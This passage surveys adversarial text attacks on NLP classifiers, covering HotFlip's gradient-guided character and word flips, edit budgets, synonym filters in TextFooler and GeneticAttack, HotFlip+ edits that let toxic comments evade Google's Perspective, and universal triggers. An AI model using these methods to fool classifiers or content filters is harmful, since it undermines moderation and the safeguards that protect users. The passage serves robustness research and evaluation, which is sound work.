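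A much faster shortcut is to compute one gradient and apply the top $r$ flips at once. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this when they needed adversarial examples quickly for training. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou used a variant that applies the best edit to every word, which avoids sorting the edits across the whole text. Both shortcuts ignore interactions between edits, so on "not bad" they could make both changes and leave the review positive.

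In the one-shot attack on translation, which edits every word, gradients made little difference for deletions and swaps. On German text, deleting one letter per word chosen with gradients lowered the translation's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, to 5.63, while random deletions lowered it to 5.73. Random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones. Gradients helped more with flips, where chosen edits lowered the score to 4.50 and random ones to 6.87, probably because a flip has many more possible outcomes to choose from. An attacker who can edit every word can ruin a translation without knowing much about the model. Choosing the edits well matters more when few edits are allowed or the goal is specific.

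### What each search costs

HotFlip's beam search needs $O(br)$ forward passes and as many backward passes. A beam search that measures the exact loss of every flip needs $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes, because it tries about $L|V|$ flips for each text in the beam at each step. The table gives approximate figures for 10 flips in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70.

| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
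|---|---|---|
| Top 10 flips at once | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy, with gradients | 10 | 10 |
| Beam of 10, with gradients | 100 | 100 |
| Greedy, with exact losses | 140,000 | 0 |
| Beam of 10, with exact losses | 1.4 million | 0 |
| Every combination | $6 \times 10^{34}$ | 0 |

The gradient beam search uses 14,000 times fewer forward passes than the exact search. Since a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, it is closer to 5,000 times faster. It chooses less accurately at each step, and according to the HotFlip poster, it needed on average one more flip than the exact search to fool the classifier.

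The gradient attack's advantage over a random one is in the number of edits more than in speed. In the greedy attack that removed a chosen word from a German sentence's translation, successful gradient attacks changed 1.9 characters on average, while successful random ones changed 6.5. The gradient attack also made about 1,900 queries to the model, compared with 7,800 for the random attack. But Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou found that the running times were comparable, because the gradient attack also has to run backward passes and sort the results.

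A wider beam seems to bring modest gains. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared searches that swap words and measure the exact effect on the model's output. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, greedy search succeeded 39.5% of the time with an average of 810 queries, while a beam of 8 succeeded 42.7% of the time with 5,546.

Changing the substitution rules had a far larger effect. When Yoo and colleagues drew replacements from HowNet, a dictionary of word meanings, and dropped a rule on embedding similarity, greedy search alone succeeded 93.2% of the time. They conclude that researchers can credit a higher success rate to a new search algorithm only if the allowed substitutions stay the same.

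### HotFlip's attack on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues reported their main character-level results in 2018, on a type of model that few people would now choose for the task. They used AG's News, a dataset with 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items in four equal classes. The classifier, CharCNN-LSTM, runs a convolutional network over the characters of each word to produce a vector for the word, and a two-layer recurrent network then processes these vectors in order. The classifier misclassified 8.27% of unaltered test items and did better than a published model that held the best results on some benchmarks.

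The attack used a beam size of 10. It could change at most 10% of the characters and could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran it on a tenth of the test set and counted a success only if the model gave a wrong answer with confidence at or above a set threshold.

The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when success required 90% confidence. With a 50% threshold, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, well under the limit. That is about 8 characters in a 200-character item, so the one-letter change to the Soweto item is smaller than typical. In a separate experiment on the full test set, with flips only and no confidence threshold, the success rate was 98.16%.

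Greedy search with the same gradients did worse, especially when the attack had to produce a confident wrong answer. This is probably because a higher confidence threshold usually takes more edits, so an early mistake can affect more later choices. The weakest attacker had no gradients and tried random character changes, keeping those that helped. It was still stronger than Belinkov and Bisk's keyboard-typo attack, because Ebrahimi and colleagues let it use any character in the alphabet.

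These results are good evidence that this classifier was fragile, and that gradients and beam search both help find its weak points. They are weaker evidence about other models, because a model that reads characters produces some vector for any misspelling, while a word-level model maps every unknown word to the same placeholder.

### What a budget leaves out

An edit budget limits how much the text changes, which is only loosely related to how much its meaning changes. A single flip can reverse the meaning of a film review, and a news item may still be readable with ten typos in it. Crowd workers did almost as well on HotFlip's altered items as on the originals.

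A limit on edits to the whole text still lets the attacker make them all in one place. In the hardest kind of translation attack, where the attacker asks for a very unlikely word, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou allowed changes to 20% of the characters. In an 81-character German sentence saying that war is no longer a competition between states, the attack stayed within this limit while changing "Wettbewerb" (competition) to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", from which no reader could recover the original word. The translation then had "throwaway" instead of "competition".

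Researchers therefore add rules about which characters an attack may change, and these rules can matter more than the limit on the number of edits. In some studies of defences, attacks may not change a word's first or last letter, edit short words, or edit the same word twice, and they may use only lowercase English letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested these rules in 2024 on a BERT model defended by an encoding that groups similar spellings together. Their attack succeeded 0.96% of the time with all the rules in place, and 98.09% of the time when they dropped only the lowercase-letter rule.

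### Budgets in newer attacks

Most current language models take pieces of words as input, so HotFlip's character gradient doesn't apply to them. Charmer, the 2024 attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses exact losses instead. It tests each position by putting a space there, picks the 20 positions where this raises the loss most, and tries every character at those positions. It then applies the best edit and ranks the positions again, since their importance may have changed. For 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, this takes about 1,800 forward passes per edit, compared with about 28,500 for testing every insertion, deletion and replacement.

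Charmer was limited to a Levenshtein distance of 10, or 20 for the longer AG's News items, but it rarely needed that many edits. On AG's News, it fooled a BERT classifier 98.51% of the time with an average of 3.68 edits. A faster version fooled Llama 2-Chat 7B on 95.47% of film-review sentences with an average of 2.55 edits. On the same task, TextFooler, which swaps whole words, succeeded 85.79% of the time and changed an average of 20.91 characters, which shows that a limit on words can still allow many character changes.

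Work since 2025 has no standard limit on the number of edits. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos in 1 to 16 tokens and found that larger models lost less of their accuracy. The 2025 certification work by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher covers Levenshtein distances of only 1 and 2, far below the limits attackers usually use.

A limit of about 10% remains common for word attacks. To test whether a hidden watermark survives, *Look It Up* (2026) lets an attacker delete or insert words amounting to 10% of a text's tokens. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead let the permitted share of changed words depend on how many queries the attacker has left. When they fixed it at 10%, success against a recurrent classifier on film reviews fell from 50.6% to 47.2%. The average share of words changed fell only from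 5.1% to 4.8%, so a reader could not tell from the average that the original limit was looser.

Liang and colleagues also limited the attack to 100 queries. Under both limits, it changed the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 93.5% of Yahoo questions by altering 1.1% of the words. After the model was trained on the task, the attack changed its answers on 46.2% of questions. Their method searches for groups of words that together keep the prediction from changing, because ranking words one at a time misses these groups.

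In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set a hard limit on the number of queries but not on the number of changed words. The share of words changed is instead part of a quality score that also includes similarity of meaning, grammar and fluency. They criticise greedy search for never revising a choice, and use random sampling that can return to a position and replace its word again.

Other researchers count the edits only after the attack. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a 97.16% success rate for a word-level beam search. The longest texts, at 1,972 words, needed changes to 4.8% of their words (about 95 words), a smaller share than for shorter texts. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) sets no limit on the number of edits and lets the attacker replace every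 word with one of its nearest neighbours in embedding space.

All of these limits apply to changes in a text that somebody else wrote. An attacker can instead add a fixed number of tokens, which replace nothing, so each can be any token in the vocabulary. The search can change the same added token hundreds of times without using up more of the budget, whereas every newly changed position in an existing text counts against the limit. The main limit on this kind of attack is therefore the amount of searching, and *FlipJev* (2026), which adds a suffix to the input, counts queries instead of edits.

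The amount of searching affects the results for both kinds of attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared two beam searches against a text-retrieval model before and after training meant to make it robust. The smaller search used 8 beams, 8 variants per beam and up to 128 steps. The larger one used 16 beams, 16 variants and up to 512 steps, which allows 16 times as many candidates. The training seemed to help much more under the smaller search, so part of the apparent robustness came from stopping the search too early.

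## Choosing substitutes by embedding similarity

When HotFlip searches over whole words, the highest-scoring flip is often unusable, such as changing "good" to "bad" in a film review. The score depends only on the gradient and the embeddings of the victim (the model under attack), so it doesn't account for whether the flip changes the correct answer. An attacker who replaces words therefore needs a substitution constraint, and the usual one requires the old and new words to have similar embeddings.

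### Two sets of vectors

The attack now uses embeddings for two purposes. The score $(e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J$ has to use the victim's embeddings because it estimates how the substitution will change the victim's loss. The constraint is meant to predict how a human reader will react, so its vectors can come from any source. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, filter words with vectors independent of those in the models they attack.

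Most of these filters use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the four-word film-review model from earlier, "good" is (2, 0), and its similarity is 1 with "fine", 0 with "film" and −0.89 with "dull". A minimum similarity of 0.8 would rule out replacing "good" with "dull" and leave "fine" as the only substitute.

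Some attacks limit the straight-line distance between the vectors instead. For vectors of length 1 this is the same rule in different units, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, show:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v).$$

A minimum cosine of 0.8 is therefore a maximum distance of 0.63.

This formula also suggests why an attacker would want separate vectors for the constraint. A flip's score can't exceed the length of the jump multiplied by the norm of the gradient. If the attacker judged similarity with the victim's own vectors, and these had length 1, a minimum cosine of 0.8 would limit every jump to about 0.63, and every score to about 0.63 times the gradient norm. With separate vectors, two words can pass as synonyms while lying far apart in the victim's embedding table, and flips between such words are the most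 useful because the longer jump allows a higher score.

### HotFlip's word-level test

Ebrahimi and colleagues tried word flips on a convolutional network that labelled sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences, as positive or negative. They allowed a flip only if it met all of these conditions:

- The cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings is above 0.8. (The paper doesn't specify which embeddings.)
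- Both words have the same part of speech.
- The original word is not a stop-word, meaning a very common word such as "the", because replacing one usually breaks the grammar.
- The two words don't share a lexeme, so "film" can't become "films".

With one or two flips per sentence, Ebrahimi and colleagues could create only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly. In one, a reviewer calls *Enigma* a good name for such an obtuse film, and the attack changes "good" to "terrific". The sentence is still an insult, but the stronger praise leads the network to classify it as positive. They found such examples intuitive but too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models.

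Their character attack had succeeded on 98.16% of news items in its least restricted test. The two results are only loosely comparable because the model, the data and the number of edits all differed, but the rules for preserving meaning surely account for much of the gap.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether the character edits confuse people. They took 600 news items that the classifier had labelled correctly and altered half so that it mislabelled them. At least three crowd workers then sorted each item by topic, with a median accuracy of 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. This is good evidence that the edits left the topic recognisable, but weaker evidence that they preserved the meaning, because a reader can often tell sport from business even in a badly damaged text. The paper reports no similar test of the 41 word-level examples.

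### Why opposites have similar vectors

A cosine filter depends on the quality of its word vectors, and ordinary word vectors are bad at distinguishing synonyms from antonyms. Most methods learn the vectors from the contexts in which words appear, assuming that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. But "expensive" and "inexpensive" appear in nearly the same contexts, as do "east" and "west".

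*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of some words in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. For "expensive", they are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". For "east", all five are other compass directions, starting with "west". An attacker who used these vectors to filter substitutes could change "an expensive mistake" to "an inexpensive mistake" and count it as a synonym swap.

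Mrkšić and colleagues were not working on attacks. They wanted dialogue systems that wouldn't send someone looking for a cheap restaurant to an expensive one. Their method, counter-fitting, takes finished vectors and adjusts them using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as $d(u, v) = 1 - \cos(u, v)$ and minimises the sum of three costs. Writing $v'$ for an adjusted vector and $\tau(x)$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, the costs are:

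$$\text{antonyms: } \sum_{(u,w) \in A} \tau\left(1 - d(v'_u, v'_w)\right)$$

$$\text{synonyms: } \sum_{(u,w) \in S} \tau\left(d(v'_u, v'_w)\right)$$

$$\text{preservation: } \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \tau\left(d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j)\right)$$

Suppose two antonyms start with a cosine of 0.7. Their distance is 0.3, so they add a penalty of 0.7, which falls to zero only once the vectors are at right angles. Two synonyms with the same cosine add a penalty of 0.3, which reaches zero when the vectors point the same way. The preservation term penalizes any increase in the distance between a word and its original close neighbours, $N(i)$, so that the adjustments don't destroy what the vectors had already captured.

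The lists contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, and the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", and those of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly".

Mrkšić and colleagues also tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity of meaning. Adjusting the vectors raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, a set of vectors already tuned for similarity. The adjusted Paragram vectors come fairly close to the average annotator, whose correlation with the combined human ranking is 0.78.

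Counter-fitting left some errors uncorrected, such as the excessive similarity of "bride" and "groom" and of "breakfast" and "dinner". A 2017 follow-up, *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, points out that the method pulls pairs of words together or pushes them apart without accounting for how this changes their positions relative to other words. The two best-known synonym attacks nevertheless use counter-fitted vectors.

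### The filters in GeneticAttack and TextFooler

Both of these attacks submit altered texts to the victim model and check its confidence instead of using gradients, so they use embeddings only to find and screen substitutes.

Alzantot and colleagues introduced the attack now known as GeneticAttack. It keeps a population of 60 altered texts and repeatedly combines and mutates the most promising ones. To mutate a text, it picks a word and finds its eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted GloVe vectors, discarding any at a distance above 0.5. It then uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words, and inserts the one that most raises the victim model's confidence in the wrong answer.

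Sources differ on how the distance limit of 0.5 is applied. Alzantot and colleagues describe the distance as Euclidean, which would correspond to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.875. The attack library described in *TextAttack* (2020) applies the limit to the squared distance, which gives a minimum of 0.75, the figure Morris and colleagues also quote.

GeneticAttack succeeded on 97% of film reviews from IMDB, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also compared the altered reviews with the originals, giving an average rating of 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues call this difference small, though it is only slightly below the midpoint of 2.5.

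TextFooler comes from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It deletes each word in turn to find out which ones the victim relies on, and then replaces the most important ones first. For each word, the filter works as follows:

1. Take up to 50 of the nearest counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine above 0.7.
2. Discard those with a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining word into the text, and use a sentence encoder to compare the result with the original.
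4. Discard any word that brings the sentence similarity below a threshold.

If any remaining candidate changes the victim model's prediction, TextFooler uses the one with the highest sentence similarity. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that most reduces the model's confidence and moves on to the next word.

The sentence encoder is the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a network that turns a passage into a single vector. It is meant to catch words that are synonyms in general but not in a particular sentence. In one film review, the attack replaced "place" in "melrose place" with "mise" when it used the word filter alone, and with "spot" when it also used the encoder. On short film reviews, the attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, a pre-trained language model, to 11.5% with the encoder and 6.2% without it. Removing the encoder also lowered average sentence similarity from 0.65 to 0.58, but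 USE computed these scores too, so they are not an independent check.

Jin and colleagues also had people label the original and altered versions. The labels matched 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The judges rated the similarity of the two versions at 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI, where 1 means similar, 0.5 ambiguous and 0 dissimilar.

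The lower figures for SNLI suggest a limit to any general similarity rule. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a premise about a running kid entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". Replacing "kid" with "girl" wouldn't change the sentiment of a film review, so whether a substitute is acceptable depends on the model's task.

### What happened when people set the thresholds

Morris and colleagues suspected that the earlier ratings were too generous because of how the researchers had worded the question. Two sentences that share most of their words look "similar" even when one changed word reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead showed crowd workers both versions with the changes highlighted and asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each combination of method and dataset, they collected ten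 answers on each of 100 successful attacks.

TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70, well below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed as the minimum. The ratings are noisy, since on average the most popular of the five answers got only about five of the ten votes. Even so, a score of 2.70 is hard to describe as preserving meaning.

This is consistent with the finding that 92.3% of labels stayed the same under GeneticAttack, because a review can remain negative while many of its details change. Many of these attacks probably count as valid successes if only the correct answer has to stay the same, but far fewer do if the text must also keep its meaning.

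Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler, and set its thresholds using people's ratings. Workers first rated pairs of words, and the researchers used the results to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between word embeddings. Morris and colleagues list TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, although the original paper gives 0.7. They attribute TextFooler's higher published success rate, compared with GeneticAttack's, to its looser constraints.

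With the minimum word similarity fixed at 0.9, they generated examples at sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 examples at each threshold. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was the same. They encoded sentences with a version of BERT trained to judge similarity instead of USE. They also used LanguageTool, a grammar checker, to reject swaps that introduced errors.

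The table gives the percentage of attacks on BERT that succeeded under each set of rules. IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes are collections of reviews. In MNLI, as in SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Rules | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
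| TFAdjusted without the word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |

The stricter rules cut success by 71 to 88 percentage points. The average meaning rating rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on Rotten Tomatoes. On Rotten Tomatoes, people also found it harder to tell altered reviews from real ones. They were right 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for TextFooler and 50% for guessing.

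The lower rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. Removing the word threshold had the largest effect. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even though every change still had to pass the 0.98 sentence threshold. This suggests that requiring a high sentence score does little on its own to stop bad substitutes.

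In film reviews, the new rules blocked swaps that the original filter had allowed, such as "powerful" to "pompous" and "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attack methods in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They had people judge individual swaps, combined the results with a probabilistic analysis, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. Such a high figure is less surprising when an attack changes many words. If each swap independently had an 80% chance of preserving meaning, nine swaps would all preserve it only 13% of the time.

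### What the filters can and can't tell apart

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause of these failures in the candidate words. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in its attacks on AG News items, they collected 30 candidates from the counter-fitted vectors and 30 from each of two methods that use BERT to generate candidates. They then classified the candidates using WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by sense.

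A synonym for one sense of a word can be wrong for another. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a fair substitute for "recommend", but "urge" belongs to a different sense of the word. The table gives the average number of each type among 30 candidates.

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
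| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

On average, even the best source gave the attacker about one correct synonym for every five words it tried to replace. The counter-fitted neighbours of "team" included "squad", but also "appliance", "computers" and "chore".

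WordNet is a strict standard, and some of the words under "anything else" may be acceptable in context, but Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to rate them. No threshold had yet removed the worst candidates, either. Taking candidates straight from WordNet doesn't solve the problem. PWWS, an attack that does this, ignores word senses, and only 20.2% of its 26,600 replacements in the examples Chiang and Lee examined matched the right sense.

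They then tested whether the thresholds could filter out bad substitutes. For each type of bad substitute, they used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the cosine similarity between word embeddings separated it from correct synonyms. Perfect separation scores 1.0, and they gave 0.5 as the score for random guessing.

Counter-fitted vectors scored 0.980 on antonyms, which Mrkšić and colleagues had designed them to separate from synonyms, and at least 0.900 on random words. They scored only 0.627 on synonyms of the wrong sense, as one might expect when each word has a single vector for all its senses. On other forms of the same word they scored 0.433, which is worse than guessing, because pairs like "vote" and "voted" have a higher cosine similarity than most true synonyms.

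Raising the similarity threshold for words favours changes of tense or number. In one headline, TFAdjusted changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted". Morris and colleagues give another example, in which changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive. HotFlip's rule against swapping words that share a lexeme would have blocked both changes.

The grammar checker, LanguageTool, should at least have caught "Voted". To test its reliability, Chiang and Lee made verbs ungrammatical in 1,039 sentences in which it had found no errors. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

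The sentence encoder did worse than the word vectors. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words at the positions TextFooler had changed, using only one type of substitute at a time. They compared each result with the original using USE, on a window of 15 words around the latest swap. Similarity fell as they replaced more words, but almost as slowly for antonyms as for synonyms, and the scores for the different types overlapped heavily. Even with random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more. Attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower, so a sentence can lose its meaning and still pass or come close.

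Two encoders trained only on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE did, though the one examined more closely still couldn't distinguish the right sense of a word from the wrong one. Two general-purpose encoders, one smaller than USE and one larger, did no better than USE. The problem may be that training seldom requires these encoders to distinguish two sentences that differ by a word or two.

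When a filter passes a bad substitute, the victim may not have made a mistake. In an example from *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020), an attack on the sentence-comparison task changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The victim correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction. USE gave the pair a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with a typical threshold would have counted the filter's error as the victim's.

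Morris then attacked the filters directly by replacing at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score high. At any given threshold, this worked less than half as often as an ordinary synonym attack on a classifier. That is somewhat reassuring about USE, but Morris ran the two attacks separately, so we can't tell from their success rates what share of an ordinary attack's successes are invalid.

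### How many valid attacks remain

TFAdjusted still succeeded on 5% to 15% of inputs, and people on average judged that most of those changes preserved the meaning, so genuine synonym attacks do exist, at least against BERT classifiers of that period. Morris and colleagues conclude that such models are relatively robust to attacks that must preserve meaning and grammar.

But the stricter thresholds may also have rejected many good attacks. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) argue in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* that the encoder is at fault, and that a better one would reject the bad substitutes while losing fewer good ones. They found that USE gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty", so any threshold that accepts the odd but positive sentence also accepts the negative one.

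Their alternative averages the sentence vectors from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, including sentiment labels. Because these classifiers have to separate praise from criticism, they score the same two pairs 0.63 and 0.95, reversing the earlier ranking.

With USE as the sentence filter, TextFooler fooled the victim model on 96.4% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, but the rate fell to 41.5% after Herel and colleagues discounted cases in which people thought the meaning had changed. With the new encoder, the raw and adjusted rates were 89.0% and 61.4%. Under TFAdjusted's stricter rules, the new encoder's rates were 12.6% and 11.8%, while the raw rate with USE was 0.3%.

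Morris and colleagues reported 10.6% for TFAdjusted on the same kind of reviews, but with a different encoder and victim model. A sentence threshold of 0.98 is probably much stricter with USE than with the encoder they used to tune it, so thresholds can't safely be copied between encoders.

The new encoder has an advantage on reviews, because some of its classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews and film-review sentences. But it also helped on offensive tweets, where accepted successes rose from 20.4% to 30.7%. The five raters in this study used a looser standard than Morris and colleagues had, since a pair needed an average score of only 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, and they were told to ignore bad grammar. The results are good evidence that a better filter finds more acceptable attacks, but they don't settle how many there are, because that depends on how strictly people judge.

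### Language models as a source of substitutes and as judges

Recent work still relies heavily on embedding similarity. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, for example, requires nearest-neighbour substitutes to lie within a set distance of the original word. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) takes candidates from a synonym tool and stops changing a text when its similarity to the original falls below a threshold. Without that limit, the attack makes so many changes that the text's meaning ends up far from the original.

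Other attacks get their substitutes from a language model. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) uses BERT to rank the candidates for each position. As the attack moves through the text, it compares the part it has already rewritten with the original and adjusts its choice of words if the similarity is too low. Unlike a fixed table of vectors, BERT takes the surrounding words into account, but a word that fits the context may not mean the same thing as the original. For example, both "good" and "bad" fit in "The film was ___". This is presumably why Chiang and Lee counted some antonyms among BERT's substitutes but none among those from the counter-fitted vectors.

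*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) includes a baseline attack that tells a language model to replace words with synonyms and keep the meaning intact. The same comparison includes an attack that uses the counter-fitted vectors Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2016.

Language models may be more useful as judges. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, to decide whether an altered text is equivalent to the original. Two people applied the same criteria to 150 examples. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other person, and 0.634 between the two people.

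On this sample, the model agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. That is a more direct validation than most cosine thresholds have had, although the people's modest agreement with each other limits how well any automatic judge can be validated. A model that judges finished examples well may still do worse inside the search, because an attack that tries thousands of substitutes and keeps whatever the judge accepts will tend to keep some that the judge should have rejected, as Morris's antonym attack did with sentence encoders.

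## Triggers, and searches that recheck the best candidates

The flip with the highest first-order estimate is often not the most damaging one, so most of HotFlip's successors use the estimate only to choose a shortlist of flips, called the candidate set. They then run the model on the text each flip produces and pick the flip with the best exact loss. This takes more forward passes than HotFlip, but far fewer than testing every flip.

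*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) used a search of this kind, HotFlip+, against a character-level classifier of toxic comments. HotFlip+ keeps a beam of three texts. For each one it estimates the effect of every flip, as HotFlip does, and discards any flip whose estimate is no better than the worst on the beam it is building. It runs the classifier on the texts that the remaining flips produce and keeps those with the lowest measured toxicity. The search stops when a text's toxicity falls below 0.5.

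| Search | Average flips | Average flips, without the hardest 15% of comments | Approximate time per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 s |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 s |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 s |
| HotFlip+, beam of 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 s |

The hardest comments consist mostly of repeated profanities, and the attacker has to disguise each one. Judging from the averages, HotFlip needed about 80 flips on these comments with a beam of 1 and 18 with a beam of 10, while HotFlip+ needed 12. On the other comments, widening HotFlip's beam made almost no difference, but rechecking reduced the number of flips by about half a flip, or nearly a quarter. HotFlip+ took nearly three times as long per comment as HotFlip with a beam of 10.

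Gil and colleagues avoided most of that computation by training a second network on HotFlip+'s edits to predict which character to change and what to change it to. The network needed 5.05 flips on average and took about 0.06 seconds per comment. A copy trained on the edits of ordinary HotFlip with a beam of 10 needed 7.5 flips, so the slower search produced better training examples. The network also needs no gradients from its target. Gil and colleagues used it to alter 136 toxic comments, and Google's Perspective no longer rated 42% of them as toxic.

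### One trigger for many inputs

The attacks described so far search for a new set of edits for each text. Wallace and colleagues instead looked for universal triggers, short token sequences that cause the same error when added to almost any input. An attacker can publish a trigger, and anyone can then use it without access to the model's parameters.

If $w$ is the trigger, $t$ the answer the attacker wants and $w \oplus x$ the input with the trigger in front, the objective is

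$$\underset{w}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[J(w \oplus x, t)\right],$$

the average loss over inputs from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice the search uses a batch of $m$ examples at a time. It averages their gradients at trigger position $j$,

$$g_j = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_j} J(w \oplus x_i, t),$$

and scores each replacement $b$ for the current token $a$ by HotFlip's formula, $(e_b - e_a) \cdot g_j$, where lower is better. Because the formula is linear in the gradient, this score equals the average of the separate estimates for the $m$ examples. A token that helps on half of the batch and does equal harm on the other half therefore scores about zero.

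Suppose the two-word film-review model from earlier receives the batch "good film" and "fine film", with "film" as a neutral trigger and "negative" as the target. The slopes of the loss are 0.881 and 0.731, which average 0.806. Changing the trigger to "dull" lowers the positive score by 1 in both reviews, so the estimated change in the average loss is −0.806, compared with a true change of −0.717.

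The full search works as follows:

1. Start with a trigger such as "the the the" and add it to every text in the batch.
2. Run the model forward and backward, and average the gradients at each trigger position.
3. At the leftmost position, take the $k$ tokens with the best estimates, try each one, and measure the exact loss on the batch. Keep the best $b$ triggers.
4. Move one position to the right, try $k$ tokens there in each of the $b$ triggers, and again keep the best $b$.
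5. After the last position, take a new batch and repeat.

For sentiment analysis, the search uses a three-word trigger, 20 candidates per position and a beam of 1, so each sweep rechecks 60 triggers on the whole batch. Wallace and colleagues report that checking several candidates instead of accepting the top one "greatly improves results". A wider beam made little or no difference for classification but helped considerably on a question-answering task. Restarting from random triggers led to a similar final loss each time, so the same model probably has many effective triggers.

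Wallace and colleagues attacked a recurrent network that classified the sentiment of film reviews, and they excluded sentiment words from the triggers. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced the network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In tests of different trigger lengths, accuracy fell to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

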